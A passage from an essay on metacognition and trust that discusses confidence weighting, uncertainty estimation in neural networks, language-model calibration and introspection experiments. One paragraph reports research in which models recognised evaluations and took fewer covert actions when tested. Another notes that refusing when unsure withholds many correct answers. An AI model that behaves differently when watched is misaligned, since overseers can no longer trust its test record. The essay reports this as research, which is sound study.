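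The weight given to the machine's estimate matters more. Suppose a person's errors are typically 10 points and the machine's are 5. The best weight is 0.8, which reduces the typical error to 4.5. An equal average gives 5.6, which is worse than using the machine's estimate alone, and the usual weight of 0.3 gives 7.2. Equal averaging beats the better of the two only if the worse one's errors are less than √3 (about 1.7) times as large. This corresponds to a slope ratio above 0.58, so equal averaging helps over a narrower range of abilities than the confidence sharing that Bahrami and colleagues studied.

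A single fixed weight, even the best one, also can't reflect how sure the machine is of each recommendation.

### Showing users how confident a system is

Colombatto and Fleming note that AI systems rarely tell people how confident they are, citing *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025). The obvious remedy is to display the system's confidence. People do respond to it, but it is less clear that seeing it improves their decisions.

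*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews several studies of how people judge and use an AI's confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that people accepted recommendations more often when the system displayed high confidence than low confidence. But their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A user who is no better than the system at a case it is unsure about has no one to pass it to, unlike a hospital that can pass Reid's marked scans to a colleague.

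The same review also describes a finding that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. If people trust every answer a little less, they will reject some correct answers as well as wrong ones.

In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured how confident users were in their own decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. They were about 0.25 points more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, and about 0.14 points more confident when its advice was correct than when it was incorrect. Explanations of the AI's uncertainty made no difference to their confidence, nor did explanations of its verdict. These small differences in reported confidence don't show whether people relied on the AI at the right times.

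People's confidence in their own answers also affects whether they take advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 trials in which 27 people initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone who adopted it half the time at a confidence of 2 would adopt it about a quarter of the time at a confidence of 4. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so the effect wasn't merely due to confident people having better answers. The analysis was exploratory and the group was small, but the result suggests that an overconfident trustor will ignore even a perfectly calibrated trustee.

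In principle, displaying an agent's confidence could help a great deal. Hofmann (2026), in *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, simulated 27 types of doctor with different levels of competence, certainty and trust. When the AI was right on 60% of two-way choices, the median improvement in the doctors' accuracy was about 16% without a confidence signal and 38% with one. But the signal was unrealistically good. The AI's confidence averaged 0.8 when it was right and 0.3 when it was wrong, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This gives an area under the type 2 curve of more than 0.99, compared with 0.87 for Reid. The simulated doctors also adjusted their trust exactly according to Hofmann's formula, which real doctors probably would not do.

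### Bad signals, bad readings and what helps

Some of these problems start with the trustee. A witness may be unsure when she picks someone out of a line-up but certain by the trial. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how this can happen if a police officer tells her she clearly made the right choice. Her confidence at trial is honest, but it came from the officer and not from her memory. Even jurors skilled at reading her manner could not detect this, so they need to know how sure she was when she first chose.

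Even an undistorted report of confidence can be hard to interpret. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that the same words or numbers can stand for very different degrees of uncertainty in different people. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that the confidence ratings of people who work together tend to converge over repeated trials. This may help partners understand each other, but if one is much better at the task, it could also hide the difference they most need to notice.

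Other problems lie with the trustor. She may take speed as a sign of certainty, assume that machines are sure of themselves, give every recommendation the same weight, or not bother to check someone who sounds certain. Better metacognition in the trustee wouldn't fix any of these by itself. A trustor can therefore meet the knowledge condition and still trust badly, because she may have good grounds for believing that an agent can judge its own accuracy, yet misread what it says about a particular case.

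The best-supported remedy is to let people see how often the trustee turns out to be right. Confident but inaccurate witnesses and advisers lost their advantage once people could see their errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reviews a study by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether people accepted its answers than its stated confidence did. Conversation helped Bahrami's pairs, but mainly when both members were about equally good at the task.

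Explanations have a mixed record. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that explanations increased appropriate switching by 12% when they referred to specific evidence in the question. Users can check that evidence, whereas an explanation of the AI's uncertainty may only repeat that it is unsure. The paper also cites research in which medical AI that showed its confidence led to more accurate diagnoses than AI that didn't.

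It also cites a study in which labels helped clinicians trust a model appropriately by showing how well calibrated it was. A similar label could give a new patient what the hospital learned from five years of Reid's reports. Next to "90% sure", it would show how often she had been right when she wrote that.

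## Artificial agents as trustees

A program could show, next to each answer, how often its past answers with the same confidence score were right. Its designers would first need to get a score from it that tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. Muntean thinks trust in a program is rational only if its designers have built in something of this kind.

### Muntean's definition for artificial agents

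Muntean's artificial agents are mainly neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numbers called weights. On his definition, H's trust in such an agent is rational when its designers have built in "a certain number" of high-level mechanisms. His examples include data uncertainty, model uncertainty and protection against overfitting. A network overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold for other cases.

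He explains model uncertainty as an algorithm's ability to correct itself, and data uncertainty as its ability to select reliable data and discard the rest. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, whose 2017 paper he cites, use the terms differently. Data uncertainty, in their sense, comes from noise in the observations, such as blur in a scan, and learning from more examples doesn't remove it. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are right, and enough further examples would remove it. Both are amounts of uncertainty in a prediction, and an agent can have a lot of either without being able to correct itself or discard unreliable data.

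Suppose a program measures the lump that Reid put at 14 mm. Three settings of its weights fit its training examples equally well, and they give 12, 14 and 16 mm. Each setting also implies that blur adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The spread of the three measurements contributes a variance of about 2.7 and the blur contributes 4, so the total is 6.7, a standard deviation of about 2.6 mm. If the hospital operates on lumps over 13 mm, the program should be about 65% confident that this one qualifies. If it used only the middle setting, it would be 69% confident. More training scans could bring the three measurements together but would not reduce the error from blur.

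Kendall and Gal's method does contain something like Muntean's idea of discarding bad data. They train a network to give both an answer and an estimate of the noise, σ, and they penalise it on each example by:

(error)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²

If the network is off by 4 mm, its penalty is 8 with an output σ of 1, but only about 1.9 with a σ of 4. If it is exactly right, the penalties are 0 and 1.4. It therefore learns to predict high noise (a large σ) only where it is often wrong, and noisy examples then have less influence on its weights. The σ for a new scan is a kind of confidence estimate, although the network was not trained to estimate σ for scans unlike those in its training data.

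Protection against overfitting gives H nothing comparable. Designers can, for instance, hold back some of the training examples and stop training when the network's performance on them starts to fall. This makes the network more accurate on new cases, but the network may still give every answer with the same confidence. Cole could have had similar protection against overfitting from a radiology course that uses scans from many hospitals.

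Because Muntean asks only for "a certain number" of mechanisms, a network whose only mechanism is protection against overfitting might meet his definition. The definition also doesn't require the mechanisms to work well, or H to have any reason to think they do, so it leaves out the knowledge condition. Muntean says he only suspects a parallel with human metacognition and isn't offering a full argument. His example is better than his definition. He wants a network with low confidence to answer "unable to classify", which would do for its users roughly what Reid's marks do for the hospital.

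### Measuring uncertainty with dropout

Muntean suggests dropout, originally a way to reduce overfitting, as a "confidence readout" for a neural network. At each step of training, the program switches off a random selection of units so that no unit depends too heavily on the others. After training, designers normally leave every unit on. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed keeping dropout on, running the same input through the network many times, and using the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. They argued that this approximates a Bayesian calculation that averages over all the weights that might be right.

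Take a toy network with four units, each of which adds evidence for a tumour (a positive number) or against one (a negative number). The network turns the total, s, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). With dropout on, each unit has a 50% chance of being off, and the network doubles the evidence from the others to compensate. There are 16 equally likely patterns of units:

| | First scan | Second scan |
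|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the four units | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 3, −2, −2 |
| Probability of a tumour with every unit on | 88% | 88% |
| Average probability over the 16 patterns | 84% | 64% |
| Patterns that favour "no tumour" | 0 | 5 |

With every unit on, the network gives the same answer for both scans. Under dropout, which switches off different units on each run, the answer stays the same for the first scan but changes for the second. A real network has too many patterns of dropped units to try them all, so its users sample some.

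Ian Osband objected in 2016 that this spread isn't a proper Bayesian measure of uncertainty, because it needn't shrink as the network learns from more data. Uncertainty about the right weights should be lower after a million scans than after a hundred, but the spread in the toy calculation depends on the weights and the dropout rate, not on the number of training scans. Gal and colleagues later proposed adjusting the dropout rate to the data, which answers part of the objection.

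Dropout also does badly when conditions change. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on data altered to be less and less like the training data. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse, and methods that were well calibrated on familiar data weren't always well calibrated on the altered data. The most robust method overall was the deep ensemble, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had introduced in 2017. To build one, designers train the same network several times from different random starting points and compare the answers. Ensembles have since become a standard choice for networks small enough to train repeatedly.

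Dropout and ensembles measure self-consistency by checking whether variants of a network agree, so they miss any mistake that all the variants share. The system can count as evaluating itself even though a separate piece of software compares the answers, because H relies on the whole system, just as a hospital could rely on Cole and his assistant together.

### How well language models know what they know

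Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are usually too large for researchers to train several copies and compare them. To estimate a model's confidence, researchers instead look at the probabilities it gives to its words, ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, or sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree in meaning. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) starts from the results of these methods.

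Yona and colleagues think most recent gains in accuracy on simple factual questions have come from models learning more facts, and few from models getting better at telling which facts they know. They cite several studies that extracted well-calibrated confidence from language models, but they found that this confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. The area under the type 2 curve, which was 0.87 for Reid, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 for models answering realistic factual questions. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The area for this measure averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. The best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, while GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Both models are now old, and newer ones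 may do better.

A model may get these scores because it has little evidence about whether it is right, rather than because it evaluates itself poorly. A first-order agent that makes the best possible use of its evidence and is right on 75% of two-way choices has an area of about 0.71. The comparison is rough, since factual questions usually have many possible answers.

A model that refuses to answer when unsure can deprive users of many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an area under the ROC curve of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by refusing to answer when unsure, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an area of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. The share falls below 5% only when the area is at least 0.95, which is higher than they have seen any method achieve on such questions.

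Some researchers think models already contain the information needed to do better, and that we lack good enough methods for reading it. Yona and colleagues doubt that this is true of rare facts. They point out that methods for detecting truth inside a model often fail on new kinds of question, and that some false answers come with high internal confidence. In one study, models trained to confess their own misbehaviour learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules, but this didn't carry over to factual errors. This evidence doesn't rule out a better method, but it is a reason not to assume one will arrive soon.

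### Expressing doubt instead of refusing to answer

People usually call any false statement by a language model a hallucination, but Yona and colleagues reserve the word for confident errors. On their definition, a model can avoid hallucinating without withholding useful answers if it says how unsure it is. Their goal, which they call "faithful uncertainty", is for a model to express doubt that matches its intrinsic uncertainty, rather than add the same warning to every answer. Intrinsic uncertainty here means how likely the model would be to give a conflicting answer if someone asked again.

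The proposal has an advantage that the simulation doesn't measure. A model that refuses to answer whenever it is less than 80% sure applies one threshold to all its users. If it states its confidence instead, and the figure is well calibrated, each user can apply the threshold that suits what she stands to gain or lose.

But faithful uncertainty reflects how consistent a model's answers are, so a model that gives the same wrong date every time is faithful if it expresses certainty. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge will remove them. They argue that faithfulness is achievable because it depends only on what is inside the model. That is plausible, but because faithfulness does not depend on whether the answers are true, a trustor still needs a record of how often the model's consistent answers are right.

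Teaching a model to be faithful is also hard. If the training examples pair "I don't know" with a question the model can answer reliably, it learns to express doubt it doesn't have. The questions it can answer also change during training, so a fixed set of examples goes out of date. Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well, tends to make models overconfident. And a model might learn to express doubt whenever a question mentions something obscure, much as Reid might have been marking every blurred scan. Researchers could test for this with questions that mention obscure people but that the model can answer reliably.

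Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can flag a single date or line of code without qualifying the rest of its answer. This would annoy users less than a general warning and show them what to check.

### Do models' reports track their internal states?

A model that says "I'm not sure" may be reporting something about itself or repeating the kind of thing people write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its reports changed too. He recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, when a prompt asked it about a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented bread. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added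 the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed one.

The best models Lindsey tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective settings. None of Anthropic's released models claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own text. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. On these figures, if half the trials contained an injection, a "yes" would almost always be right, but a "no" would be right only about 56% of the time.

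In a related experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and then asked the model about it. The model answered that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether a word was its own, so an experimenter can cause a wrong judgment by altering them.

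Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes, not merely because the model has read its own output. The report must also come from a representation of that state rather than express the state directly, as when an urge to say "love" comes out as "love". He admits that he has only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds some evidence by identifying components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it locates the injection.

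*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same ability in models whose weights are public. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. Tests on successive versions of another model, OLMo, showed that it learned to tell the difference during training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not during training to imitate good answers. In Gemma, some internal features respond to the injection and suppress features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Mostly separate mechanisms identify the injected concept. Models may also notice other disturbances. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a paper by Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues on models that recognise dropout applied to their activations.

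The main criticism comes from *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when he had injected something, so a model that could only tell that something was odd would have done just as well. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with no injection. Four open-weight models often mistook the prompt's effect for an injection, even when the instructions explained the difference. The problem resembles the one with Reid's blurred scans, since the models may be responding to strangeness in general rather than monitoring their own processing.

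They also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict facts about their own internal states. In one experiment, misleading text contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by suggesting that the capital of France was Rome. The model then had to predict which of three categories described the strength of its competing internal beliefs. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time on one measure and 42% on another. A simple classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% and 50% of the time. Since the classifier did better without access to the model's internal states, the model's accuracy doesn't show that it introspected.

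*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed. It describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Singh and colleagues add that a model could predict its own behaviour by simulating what it would do, without representing its own states.

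Noticing an injected thought about bread is also a different skill from noticing a wrong answer, and a model might have one without the other. A trustor who knows how a model's stated doubts relate to its errors can therefore leave much of this dispute unresolved, unless the model will face new kinds of questions.

### Having uncertainty and reporting it

A model can register something internally and still deny it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied injections, although the probabilities it gave to possible answers showed that it had registered them. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma's training to refuse certain requests also suppressed its reports of injections. When they removed the internal pattern associated with refusal, the model detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.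 If half the trials contained an injection, a "no" from the original model would be right 53% of the time, compared with 72% for the altered one.

Models can also misdescribe what they have registered. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) studied injected concepts in models that process both images and text. When given a picture, some models stopped reporting an injected thought and often reported seeing the concept in the picture. Adding a pattern associated with reporting restored correct reports under one prompt. Under another, the model reported more injections but was no better at identifying them. A model's failure to report something is therefore weak evidence that it has registered nothing, and getting it to report more does not always make its reports more accurate.

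An agent's uncertainty can be useful even if the agent never reports it. Yona and colleagues describe an agent that searches the web when it is unsure of a fact and relies on its memory when it isn't. It needs to judge its own uncertainty well, but its user may notice only that more of its answers are right. If the agent can't get more evidence, it should tell the user about its doubt, because she may be able to ask someone else. If it changes its answer whenever it has a doubt, it may spoil more answers than it corrects, as Lund did.

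Conversely, a model can express doubt that has nothing to do with its internal state. H can find out whether the model's stated doubts are useful by comparing them with its errors, as Reid's head of department did.

It is harder to judge a model from its record if it behaves differently during tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models sometimes recognised tests as tests and took fewer covert actions when they did. A good test record from such a model is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, so anyone deciding whether to trust it should give more weight to unpredictable checks on its ordinary work.

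### Does a trustee need a self?

Some philosophers think that artificial agents would lack something trust requires even if their confidence were accurate. In *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents* (2025), the philosopher Jeff Buechner argues that they lack a self. He starts by claiming that even a perfect record doesn't justify trust. Jack may have done a task every time Jill asked, but only because he felt like it, and he may not feel like it next time. To trust him, Jill must think that he ought to do it, and Jack must know that he is responsible for doing it.

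Buechner argues that an artificial agent can't know this about itself because it can't understand the word "I". He uses John Perry's example of a shopper who follows a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket before realising that it comes from his own cart. No description of the culprit, however detailed, will help him until he thinks "that's me". On Buechner's view, an artificial agent can never have that thought, so it might know that agent D has promised to do something without knowing that it is agent D.

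He concludes that people can trust artificial agents only as stand-ins for humans. A passenger who trusts a ticket machine is really trusting the airline. In a stricter version of his theory, trust also requires both parties to trust themselves, so no artificial agent can qualify.

His argument depends on the claim that no program can have or even simulate a self, which he plans to defend in a forthcoming book. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that an artificial agent can't evaluate its own answers. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, the agent needs a confidence variable and a record of its answer, but not the thought that the answer is its own. Similarly, a cart with a sensor under its basket could stop when sugar began to leak, without having to identify itself as the leaking cart.

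Buechner comes close to requiring metacognition when he defends self-trust. He considers the objection that someone too tired to drive may trust a friend to drive without trusting himself. He replies that this person still trusts himself to recognise when he shouldn't drive. That is a second-order competence, and a program that passes on its doubtful scans has a limited form of it. Buechner would answer that self-trust also requires knowing what it is like to trust, but it is hard to see why a patient should need whoever reads her scans to know this.

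His argument is stronger as an account of what trust is. If a program can't take responsibility or owe anyone an apology, then on Hawley's view we only rely on it, as we do on a shelf. Muntean rejects this restriction and applies "trust" to machines too. The choice of word doesn't change how often the program is right or what a patient can lose, but it may affect whom she blames if things go wrong. On Buechner's account, she can at least look to the people who run the program.

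A machine that stands in for an organization still needs some kind of monitoring. Buechner says a broken ticket machine no longer counts as a stand-in for the airline, so somebody has to notice that it is broken. He also imagines an agent that never does its task because a bug makes it mistake the task for another agent's. The airline's staff could watch for such failures, but if there are too many machines, the machines will have to detect some of their own faults.

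### Metacognition in human–AI teams

*Mutual Trust in Human–AI Teams Relies on Metacognition* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, argues that people and AI systems can't trust each other as teammates without metacognition. The long-term goal it describes is AI that is increasingly like a human. The chapter argues that such an agent must be able to explain what causes events and attitudes, including its own attitudes, and that this requires metacognition, supported by models of human memory and knowledge of language. Nirenburg, McShane and Oruganti (2025), in *Metacognition in Content-Centric Computational Cognitive C4 Modeling*, also call metacognition necessary for agents meant to emulate human behaviour.

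Metacognition has a particular use in teams, because partners who are about equally good at a task can do better together than alone if they share their confidence, as Bahrami's pairs did. In a team of Reid and a program, both have to share their confidence, because each has to determine when to defer to the other.

But a team doesn't always need its members to judge their own answers. The hospital can instead give each of them only the kind of scan they are known to read well, as Cole's head of department did with him. The argument also depends on what the agent is for. An agent meant to resemble a human may well have to explain its own attitudes, but a hospital that wants accurate readings doesn't need that resemblance. An agent that explained itself as people do might also be wrong about itself as often as people are.

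*Trustworthiness and co-cognition in artificial intelligence systems* argues that a trustworthy system needs something else, co-cognition, which means reacting specifically to the same objects that matter to its user. Cole would fail this test if he responded to dark edges instead of tumours, however good his record at the old hospital. The test addresses a weakness of confidence, since a program that has learned the wrong cue may also be confident for the wrong reason. But confidence is still needed, because a program that responds only to tumours could miss faint ones, and the hospital would want to know in which scans.
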